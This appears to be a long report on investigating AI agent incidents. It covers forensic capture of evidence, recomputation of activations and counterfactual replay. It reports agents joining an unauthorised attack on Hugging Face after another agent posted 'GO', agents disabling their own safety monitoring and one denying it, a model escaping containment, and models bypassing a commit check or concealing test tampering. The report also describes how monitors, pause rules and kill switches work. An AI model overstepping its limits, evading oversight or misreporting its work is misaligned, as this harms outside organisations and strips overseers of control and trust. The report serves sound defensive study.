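In some transcripts, it is unclear even whether an agent knew it was doing wrong. OpenAI describes an agent that held back on the grounds that it should not harm real systems outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead, writing "GO authorization arrived!" It may have mistaken the message for real permission, or it may have used the message as an excuse. An investigator could learn more by running the model many times from that point, sometimes without the message and sometimes with a reminder that other agents cannot grant permission. But OpenAI had sealed the model by the time the outside investigators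 arrived.

### The sealing of the main model

In a July 28 update to its first notice about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the technical report, the company also moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

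None of these accounts gives a reason for sealing the model, but a plausible one is to prevent theft. Agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster and obtained credentials for the service that stores the company's secrets. While OpenAI was unsure who or what still held working credentials, an unencrypted copy of a model good at hacking was dangerous even if nobody was running it. Sealing the model also kept OpenAI's own teams from restarting it in an environment with the same weaknesses.

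Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that critics in July asked for more information, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI did not have to unseal the model to produce the August accounts, which largely met these demands.

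But disclosure cannot replace experiments on the model. Wijk and colleagues name three topics that their agreement with OpenAI left out:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to address it

They do not attribute these omissions to the sealing, and investigators could study two of the topics without running the model. Older transcripts might reveal a pattern. OpenAI has already examined training records and found that agents increasingly probed systems beyond their task during one of the runs that contributed to the main model. The training sometimes rewarded them for it. But no record can show whether the agents would have gone further in circumstances that never occurred. While the model stays sealed, investigators also cannot measure how often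 it would repeat the attack, or compute its activations to see whether they fit the reasoning it wrote.

In one experiment after the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI does not say which model it tested. If it ran the test after the model from the incident was sealed, it probably used a different model, and the result may not apply to one trained to be unusually persistent.

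GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, and the investigators used it to analyse the transcripts. It could replace the main model in a rerun, but only about 5% of the attackers were instances of it, so its behaviour would be weak evidence about the other attackers.

OpenAI encrypted the weights and has not reported destroying them, so it could later let a small team run the model without tools on an isolated machine. Waiting would do the investigation little harm as long as the exact text that the agents read survives. That seems better than leaving the model open to researchers in July, when OpenAI did not know what its agents still controlled. The objection to sealing the model becomes stronger once OpenAI has secured its systems, because keeping every investigator out then protects the company from much less and leaves the same questions open.

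### OpenAI's new rules for pausing

After the incident, OpenAI extended the automated monitors that read its models' chains of thought and connected them to a paging system. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

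Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert continues only if somebody shows that the alert is wrong. On June 27 the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it, although the agents were doing what the tool had detected. On July 19 a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, about five hours before responders began stopping the runs. Even if the notification had taken 30 minutes, the pause would have come by 13:03, well before 14:43, when the timeline shows agents reading the 956 secrets. However, the rule might not have applied, because a security tool raised both alerts and OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors.

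OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, it used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors it used in its own review. If the current monitors include those improvements, they were tested on a case their designers had already studied, and the next incident may look different.

OpenAI made some changes for reasons other than the attack. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level.

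A pause rule also depends on a stop command that works. On September 20, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including training and testing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models if it goes down, so an agent that disabled it would also stop itself.

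A halt takes 35 seconds, but the decision to halt may take 30 minutes, so nearly all the delay comes from people. OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, and it described one such arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Training now runs without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

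### Agents that weakened their monitoring in October

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases that closely resemble the hypothetical agent that deletes its monitor. Agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while working on tasks, and one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and between them they disabled alerts and removed a monitor (Radar Digital, *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms*, 2026). *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes the tasks as routine coding. OpenAI did not count the cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

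The agents treated routine instructions as permission to change the monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the agents were over-persistent, that would not show whether they knew that their instructions did not cover the monitoring.

The denial is just as ambiguous. The agent may have lied, or compaction may have removed the command from its context, so that it wrongly reported never having given it. An investigator would need the exact text that was in the agent's context when it answered. If the command was still there, an innocent explanation is less likely, though the agent could still have misread its own record.

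These cases look easier to explain than the July attack because they involved routine work inside the company that built the models. OpenAI still could not explain them, which suggests that the size of the July incident was only part of the difficulty.

### What a case report can establish

OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so developers can no longer treat such an attack as hypothetical. The problem is not confined to one company. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models gained access to real organisations during tests. These are only the incidents that somebody noticed and a company disclosed, so counting them doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

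Percentages from a single incident can mislead. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack on Hugging Face grew, over 90% joined the attack. But these agents had already found the board and begun using it, and at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched ever did so (about 1,200 of tens of thousands). OpenAI assembled most of the transcripts by searching for contact with the board, so they contain almost nothing about agents that had similar tasks and never looked for help. The 533 agents were also far from independent, since most were copies of one model and they were reading each other's messages.

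In July, agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were cheating and acting outside their task. These admissions deserve more trust than the motives the agents gave for joining, such as wanting to help their peers, because an agent trying to look innocent would have no reason to write them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

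The hardest thing to establish is why the agents acted as they did. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and the figures fit that explanation well. But agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to use its full allowance. The transcripts alone can't separate the effect of the impossible task from that of the extra reasoning. Some agents with the same weights also read about the attack and refused to take part, so neither the model nor the message board fully determined what an agent did. To separate these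 causes, someone would have to give fresh agents the same unsolvable tasks with different limits on reasoning, tell some of them that they may give up, and count how many still try to get out.

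## Capturing records and machine state before they disappear

A developer that clears a message board or reinstalls a compromised machine, as OpenAI did in July 2026, permanently loses evidence unless it has kept copies. Digital forensics, the practice of collecting and examining evidence from computers, has long-standing rules for avoiding such losses. These rules suit the computer an agent works on better than they suit the model, because an investigator can often recompute what happened inside a model months later.

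### Collecting the most fragile evidence first

The best-known rule is the order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how soon it disappears. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), better known as RFC 3227, tells investigators to start with the contents of the processor, then copy main memory and the list of running programs. Temporary files come next, followed by the disk, logs on other machines, the network layout and finally archives.

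Brezinski and Killalea also advise investigators to collect first and analyse later, and not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting. Main memory is lost when the power goes off, and an intruder may have changed the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. If the agent that deleted its monitor used a script it never saved to disk, the only copy may be in memory.

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) recommends recording network connections before memory because connections can time out. It also warns that examining a running machine always changes it, since almost every command alters memory. An intruder may also have replaced the machine's own programs with versions that return false information or delete files. NIST therefore recommends that investigators bring their own tools on write-protected media and decide in advance when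 collecting volatile data is worth the risk.

Switching the machine off also destroys evidence, including everything in memory. An orderly shutdown closes open files but deletes temporary ones, and it may prompt a malicious program to remove its own traces. Cutting the power preserves the temporary files but can corrupt any files that were open.

Developers face a similar choice when they stop an agent. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes how a harness creates a container for the agent's commands and removes it when the task ends. A developer who stops a suspect agent by letting the harness finish normally may therefore delete the files the agent worked on. Killing the harness abruptly may leave the container in place, but could lose the last lines of the transcript if the harness had not yet written them to disk.

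### Why copying live memory disturbs it

Copying the memory of a running machine takes time, and programs keep changing the memory in the meantime. Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, defined three criteria for judging the result:

- A copy is correct if it contains exactly the values that were in memory when the tool read them.
- A copy is atomic if it shows no signs of activity that went on during the copying. If it includes the effect of an event, it must also include the cause.
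- A copy has integrity, with respect to a chosen moment, if no value changed between that moment and the time the tool copied it.

Suppose a harness keeps the commands it has sent in one part of memory and their results in another. A tool copies the commands, the agent then deletes the monitoring file, and the tool copies the results. Each value was correct when it was copied, but the copy contains the result of the deletion without the command that caused it. An investigator might wrongly suspect that another program deleted the file.

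Gruhn and Freiling (2016) measured timing errors in memory copies in *Evaluating atomicity, and integrity of correct memory acquisition methods*, using a program that filled memory with counters and kept increasing them. If four regions of a copy read 0, 0, 40 and 0, the tool copied the third region 40 ticks later than the rest. If all four read 42, the copy is consistent, but it shows the memory as it was 42 ticks after the investigator chose to start.

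In a test of 12 memory-capture tools, those that paused the program or the whole machine, including two that worked on virtual machines, scored perfectly for both atomicity and integrity. Tools that ran inside the live system produced smeared copies and overwrote part of the memory they were meant to save. The test computer had only 2 GB of memory, and smearing is likely to be worse on a large server because copying takes longer.

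Smearing can ruin a copy. *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling, 2025) describes an experiment by Pagani and colleagues in which more than 80% of the copies contained inconsistencies. Pagani's team tried to reconstruct a program's chain of function calls, which shows what the program was doing at the time, and succeeded in one attempt out of ten. They got correct results after changing the tool to copy the most important pages of memory first.

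Pausing the machine keeps its memory from changing while the investigator copies it. If the machine has to keep running, Ottmann and colleagues show that copy-on-write works almost as well. The system saves the old contents of each memory page just before a program overwrites it, so the finished copy shows memory as it was when copying began.

According to Rzepka, Ottmann and Freiling, most practitioners still use tools that run inside the live system, because these are widely available and better methods can't always be used. Developers of AI agents are in a better position because they often run agents in containers or virtual machines, which they can pause from outside.

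Pausing a virtual machine also stops any "deadman switch", Brezinski and Killalea's term for a program set to wipe evidence when the network connection fails. The program may wipe the evidence as soon as someone resumes the machine offline, so investigators should resume only a copy.

### Which evidence disappears first in an AI system

The 2002 ranking leaves out prompts, weights and activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a ranking of nine layers for AI systems, starting with the memory of the GPUs and similar chips that run models.

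| Layer, most volatile first | What it contains | Can investigators recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Activations, the KV cache and requests in progress | Rarely, and usually only if someone set up the capture beforehand |
| 2. Context window | The full text given to the model | Only if the serving software logged or intercepted it |
| 3. Network and tool traffic | Requests and responses in transit | Only if a capture was already running |
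| 4. Host memory | The working state of the harness and serving software | In principle, but tools for interpreting it are immature |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Usually, if logging was on |
| 6. Retrieval stores | Documents that the system searches | Yes, but the contents keep changing |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved tool calls and notes | Yes, where the harness saves them |
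| 8. Weights | The trained parameters | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and history | The data and process that produced the model | Usually only by the original developer |

The volatile layers often survive only if someone arranged to record them before the incident. The stable layers don't need this preparation, but they usually belong to the company that built the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to reach.

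They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant, which runs on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, documents and tool calls, and can show that a suspicious document does not cause the behaviour by itself. Only the model's developer can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator who arrives later learns that the developer has already updated the model.

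In the July attack, too, Hugging Face could examine what the intruders had done to its machines, but OpenAI had the transcripts that helped explain why. When an agent deletes its own developer's monitor, the developer is the injured party and may hold all nine layers. Outsiders then have difficulty checking the developer's account.

Weights can be less stable than the ranking suggests, because they change with every update during training. The research model that escaped in September 2026 was in a training environment. If nobody saves the exact weights in such a case, investigators may have only a version from shortly before or after the incident.

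### What investigators recovered from a real agent

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined how much of this evidence an agent leaves on disk. They studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as Telegram. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action they performed with it, and compared consecutive copies to identify which files had changed.

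The session transcripts were the richest source. They recorded the user's messages, any reasoning the model's provider had sent, and each tool call with its arguments and result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it. Gruber and Hilgert also found earlier versions of the configuration, notes the agent had saved, and records of its scheduled tasks.

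At startup, OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts the program to look around could destroy logs. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw may also remove an entry from its list of helper agents as soon as the helper finishes, or about an hour after creating the entry.

OpenClaw never saves the full context window the model received. Investigators have to reconstruct it from the transcript, the notes and the logs, and they may not be able to tell which tools the model could use at the time. In the case of the deleted monitor, they might not know whether the model had read the file explaining what the monitor was for.

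Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five groups:

- reasoning, or how the agent arrived at its choices
- identity and configuration, or what the agent was and could do
- knowledge, including saved notes and user profiles
- communication with users and other outside parties
- actions and their effects

One transcript can supply evidence for several groups. The scheme also helps investigators notice what is missing. When Gruber and Hilgert applied it to an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, they found that the study had recovered no evidence of reasoning and no structured records of actions. AutoGen had largely abandoned its runtime logging, and the earlier researchers had not considered these kinds of evidence.

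Gruber and Hilgert also distinguish traces that ordinary software writes by fixed rules from traces that depend on the model's choices. OpenClaw's configuration files followed the same pattern in every run. But when a user asks for a reminder, the agent may create a scheduled job or edit a file of recurring tasks, so it may have set a reminder even if an investigator finds no scheduled job.

The study covered one agent on one operating system and left out main memory and network traffic. To preserve memory as well as files, a developer needs a snapshot of the running machine.

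### What a developer can freeze today

A useful snapshot combines files and memory from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that a running program holds files open and relies on what it has already read from disk. If someone restores its memory alongside files from a different time, the program may act on contents that no longer exist.

Dong and colleagues compare several ways of saving an agent's sandbox. They measured the times for CubeSandbox, E2B and DeltaBox on coding tasks.

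| Tool | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker commit | Files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | Memory | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CubeSandbox | Files and memory | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Files and memory | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Files and memory | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Saving a suspect agent's sandbox takes about ten seconds with even the slowest method, so the delay is hardly a reason not to do it. DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues built, is much faster because it saves only what has changed. In their tests, each agent step changed an average of about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the file data.

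At that speed, a developer could take a snapshot after every tool call and preserve the machine's state from before and after the agent deleted its monitor. But DeltaBox takes snapshots so that agents can backtrack and try something else, and it discards those that an agent's search can no longer use. A developer who wants to keep them as evidence would have to change that.

These tools save nothing outside the agent's machine. If an agent changes a customer database, a snapshot of its sandbox may contain the agent's report of the change, but not the database. Guo and colleagues built Planarian, which records how to undo an agent's changes to supported outside services, for instance by keeping the original values of database rows. In tests on system and database administration, tasks took 1% to 3% longer with Planarian.

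The same records would show an investigator what the agent had overwritten. The investigator should read them without performing the undo, which would change the live database again. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, cannot be undone.

An agent's commands often run on a different machine from its model, and then a snapshot of the sandbox contains none of the model's activations. Saving a GPU's memory became practical only recently. *CRIU* (2024) reports tests of a tool for saving running Linux programs, in which every attempt with a GPU program failed. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes a working method that relies on new functions in the drivers for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

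On NVIDIA chips, the method blocks new GPU operations, waits for current ones to finish and copies the GPU's state into main memory. It then saves the whole program to disk. In a test on a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model that used 54 GB of memory on one H100 GPU, saving took 77 seconds and restoring took 39. *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that saves GPU state in 72% less time than NVIDIA's own tool.

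Large models usually run on several GPUs, which the standard tools don't yet handle well. *Foundry* (2026) notes that developers can't directly apply NVIDIA's driver functions to models spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* still describes multi-GPU snapshots as something to test. A research prototype in *Concordia* (2026) saved changes to a KV cache on two GPUs in 11 milliseconds, but that cache was only 33.6 MB.

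The commercial tools also serve a different purpose. NVIDIA designed Dynamo Snapshot to start new copies of a model quickly. It saves a model server before it handles any requests, and leaves out the unused KV cache. For one small model, this shrinks the snapshot from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB. If an investigator used the same settings during an incident, the tool would discard nearly everything in GPU memory that relates to the agent.

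A busy model server also handles many people's requests together, so taking a snapshot of its memory would capture uninvolved people's conversations and interrupt their work. Brezinski and Killalea advise investigators not to collect information from places where they have no reason to look. In most cases a developer can avoid this intrusion by obtaining the activations another way.

### Recomputing activations from the tokens

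In ordinary memory forensics, an investigator who fails to copy a machine's memory usually can't recover it, because its contents depend on everything the machine did beforehand. But anyone who has a model's weights and the exact tokens can recompute its activations almost exactly.

The tokens also take up far less space. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning each layer represents a token as 8,192 numbers. In each layer, each of the 8 key-value heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. Every number takes up 2 bytes.

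| Item | Size per token | Size for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 4 bytes | 0.4 MB |
| KV cache | 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 80 layers = 327,680 bytes | 33 GB |
| One activation vector per layer | 8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 layers = 1,310,720 bytes | 131 GB |

The leading 2 in the KV cache calculation counts the key and the value. The activations take up about 330,000 times as much space as the tokens, even counting only one of the several vectors each layer computes. If the 1,300 transcripts from the July attack averaged 100,000 tokens each, their tokens would take up about 0.5 GB and their activations about 170 TB. The weights take up 140 GB, but the developer needs to store them only once.

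Recomputation is also quick. A forward pass over 100,000 tokens takes roughly 27 quadrillion operations for this model, which a server with eight H100 GPUs should finish in well under a minute.

This changes the order of collection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put accelerator memory first because it disappears soonest, but an investigator who has the tokens and the weights loses little without it. The context window matters more because nobody can recompute it, and saving it takes only 0.4 MB per run.

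The record must contain the token IDs as well as the text. The same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens, so converting it back into tokens doesn't always recover the ones the model wrote. The record also needs the parts of the prompt users don't see, such as the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. If compaction replaced earlier text during the run, investigators need the version the model had at each point.

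Dehghantanha and Homayoun list many things that can change the result when an AI system is run again, including the random seed, the state of the tools and the contents of retrieval stores. Most of these don't affect recomputation, because they influence which text the model reads or writes, and the recorded tokens already reflect that. The investigator still needs the exact version of the model and, ideally, the same software and hardware.

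### Why recomputed activations can differ

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still leaves 256. Adding the two 1s first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

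Several things can change the order of the additions. A server processes requests in batches, and its software may divide the work differently depending on how busy the server is. The original run produced its tokens one at a time, but an investigator will usually process the whole transcript at once. A different type of GPU or newer software may also change the order.

The errors can grow in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one receives the token, and this can change the token's activations considerably. In some designs each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so other people's requests in that batch can also affect where a token goes.

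Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the combined effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They ran the same prompt 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, set to always choose the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. They then rewrote the key operations so the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

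The method slows inference. In a test with a smaller model, work that took 26 seconds with the usual software took 42 seconds with the new operations. Even so, the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have since added similar modes.

Such a mode helps an investigator most if the developer was already using it when the incident happened. If the investigator turns it on afterwards, the new runs will agree with one another, but they may differ slightly from the original run. Fixing the order of additions for every batch size doesn't guarantee the same results on a different type of GPU.

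Small numerical differences matter less for recomputation than they did for the 1,000 answers, where one changed token altered everything the model wrote after it. When an investigator feeds in the recorded tokens, rounding errors can't change the text. They could still affect a finding if a probe's reading is close to its threshold, or if they cause a token to be routed to a different expert. Investigators can repeat the computation with several batch sizes to see whether the finding holds.

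Developers can prepare a better check by logging the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. At 4 bytes per token, this adds at most another 0.4 MB to a run of 100,000 tokens. If an investigator later recomputes the probabilities and they closely match the logged ones, the investigator probably has the right weights and text.

An updated model is a more serious problem, because careful arithmetic can't correct for the wrong weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update or retire a model without telling anyone. An outside investigator could then study a different model without realising it, and would need some proof that the model was the same one.

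### What to save at once and what can wait

A developer who discovers that an agent has deleted its monitor should pause the agent's machine from outside, leaving the task unfinished, and suspend every automatic process that deletes logs, containers or old versions of the model. The developer should then immediately save the following items, which may be impossible to recreate.

| Save at once | Why it can't wait |
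|---|---|
| Exact tokens, including hidden instructions | The serving software may discard them when the request ends |
| Network connections and responses in transit | Pausing the agent's machine doesn't pause the servers it was talking to |
| Memory and files of the agent's machine | The harness may delete the container, and a restart empties the memory |
| Logs and lists of helper agents | Some programs delete them within hours |
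| Databases, message boards and retrieval stores | Other people and agents keep changing them |
| Exact weights, if the model is in training or about to be retired | The next update may overwrite them, or the provider may delete them |
| Model version, settings, software and type of GPU | Staff may change them without keeping a record |

Investigators can put off capturing activations and the KV cache as long as the tokens and weights are safe. They can also examine the saved disk and memory later, since a copy doesn't change. Training data can usually wait too, if someone has told the staff who manage it not to delete anything.

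A company that only uses another firm's model can't save the weights or the hidden parts of the prompt. It should keep everything it sent and received, including timestamps and the reported model version, and immediately ask the provider to preserve the rest.

If nobody logged the tokens, preserving GPU memory becomes urgent, because the KV cache may be the only remaining trace of what the model read. An investigator with the weights could in principle recover the text by testing which tokens produce the stored keys and values. But the server may overwrite the cache within seconds of finishing the request, so a developer would be unwise to depend on it.

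## Replaying the incident with simulated tools

A transcript records only one course of events. It may show that a coding agent deleted its monitor after reading a complaint about slow performance, but not whether the agent would have deleted it without the complaint. A developer who has saved the exact tokens, the files and the weights can test this by putting a fresh instance of the model in the same situation, with and without the complaint.

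*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a test of this kind is needed to support any claim that something in an agent's history caused it to act. Someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. A reader may blame the step in which the agent issued the refund, although the agent had decided to do so one step earlier. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, the best method identifies the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

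### How a replay works

Suppose the agent deleted its monitor at step 40 of its run. Investigators could replay the incident like this:

1. On a machine with no network connection, restore the agent's files and memory as they were just before step 40.
2. Give a fresh instance of the model the exact tokens that the agent had in its context at that moment.
3. Put a stand-in in place of every outside service. It returns the recorded response if the agent makes the same request as before, and an invented response otherwise.
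4. Let the model continue, and record each command it writes. The harness runs the commands only on the restored copy, or doesn't run them at all.
5. Discard the copy, restore it again and repeat, perhaps a hundred times.

The model picks its tokens partly at random, so investigators need to replay the incident many times and measure how often the behavior recurs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite research that calls this randomness a fundamental limit on reconstruction. If the model deletes the monitor in 30 of 100 replays, the true rate is probably between 22% and 40%.

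If investigators only want to know whether the model would write the delete command, they can stop each run at that command and don't need simulated services. They need simulated services to see what the model does next, such as reporting the deletion or hiding it. A language model can simulate these services, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests that some are harder to imitate than others. In its reasoning before each response, the paper's simulator corrected itself about 17 times per turn when imitating a terminal, compared with about 10 on average. A terminal is harder because the simulator has to keep track of everything that earlier commands changed. Investigators can avoid this problem by running a real terminal on the restored files and simulating only the services they can't copy.

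*If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds two practical requirements. The company has to monitor its internal agents, and the monitors must raise few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work.

### Finding the step that mattered

Resampling means running the model again from an earlier point in the transcript, so that it generates everything after that point again. By comparing several points, investigators can find where the outcome became likely. If 5% of continuations after step 10 end in the deletion, 6% after step 25 and 80% after step 26, then something in step 26 caused most of the increase. In a long run, investigators can resample from the middle, check whether the rate is already high there, and repeat the search in whichever half contains the rise. Ten rounds would narrow 1,000 steps down to one, provided that the rate rises only once.

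The decisive point may come surprisingly early in a transcript. Aditya and Gerson asked models to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in at most 15 guesses. A program answered "higher" or "lower" but was wrong 30% of the time, and its source code showed which file held the number. Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading the file in 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers kept only the first paragraph of its reasoning from one of those six runs and resampled the rest, the model cheated in 25 of 29 runs. That paragraph described only the task and its rules, so an investigator who began at the first mention of cheating would have started too late.

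Investigators can also use resampling to test how a single sentence of reasoning affects what a model does next. When DeepSeek R1 concealed tampering with a test, Aditya and Gerson ran it 50 times from just before each sentence of its reasoning and 50 times from just after. The rate of concealment was 21 percentage points higher after one sentence, which noted that an earlier instance had already done the tampering, than before it. With 50 runs on each side, chance alone can produce a difference of about 10 points, and this was the largest of many differences, so the result is only suggestive. The researchers resampled only two traces.

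Random variation also affects methods that replace a step instead of resampling it. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. But if the agent would succeed in 10% of reruns anyway, ten replacements that make no difference have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats the replay with the same replacement and measures the fraction of successes, which is more reliable. Investigators should also rerun the original step unchanged to get a success rate for comparison.

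### Testing an explanation

In a counterfactual edit, investigators change one thing in the agent's instructions or surroundings and measure how the rate of the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the method with a system that looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 responses to each version. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B described the range of a function wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

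Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2. Most of the cases came from ordinary chatbot conversations, so investigating a long agent run would cost more, but the expense is small compared with the harm of misjudging a serious incident.

A prediction test takes an explanation and works out what the model should do in a new situation if the explanation is right. Statements about what a model believed also imply predictions. In a summary of their work, Karvonen and colleagues note that a finding such as "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" reassures people only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it hadn't viewed doing so as legitimate. The two main explanations for the deleted monitor lead to different predictions.

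| Change in the replay | If the agent took the monitor for useless code | If the agent was avoiding oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A comment explains what the monitor is for | It stops deleting it | It may continue |
| The monitor no longer slows the program | It leaves it alone | It still deletes it |
| Another useless file causes the delay | It deletes that file | It still targets the monitor |

Adding the comment is the most obvious change to try, but if the deletions then stop, that is only weak evidence that they were an honest mistake. A capable misaligned model may prefer to act where it can plausibly claim ignorance, and of the three changes, only the comment removes that excuse.

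### The case of the blocked commit

*Model Incrimination*, by Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), tries these methods in six environments where models behave in concerning ways. The researchers first read the chain of thought to find possible explanations, then test them by changing the environment. Because nobody knows the models' true motives, the researchers look for agreement between independent experiments.

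In one environment, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve a software library. It had to set up a type checker, a program that finds certain errors in code, to run before every commit (a saved set of changes). It then had to add a small marker file and commit it. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs. It often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors "would be a lot of work", and sometimes that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

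The researchers first tested whether Kimi was avoiding effort. If it was, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly as they removed errors. The alternative explanation was that Kimi mistakenly thought it shouldn't fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes advise against fixing them when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

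They then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would catch the workaround, so a model trying to hide something should choose a narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing the errors. Kimi never showed this pattern.

The result proved little, because Kimi could have known it was breaking the rules and still not chosen the narrow review. It may have suspected a test or been confused by the choice. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. This last possibility matters most in judging whether Kimi was misaligned, because a harmful act counts as misalignment if the model knew the act went against the developer's wishes, whether or not it hid the act afterwards. Kimi's remark that its approach was more proper suggests it at least knew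 its approach differed from the user's.

Investigators also need enough runs to catch rare behavior. At a workaround rate of 13%, 100 runs yield about 13 workarounds. If Kimi tried to hide one in 20 workarounds, investigators would need about 59 workarounds, or about 450 runs, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attempt.

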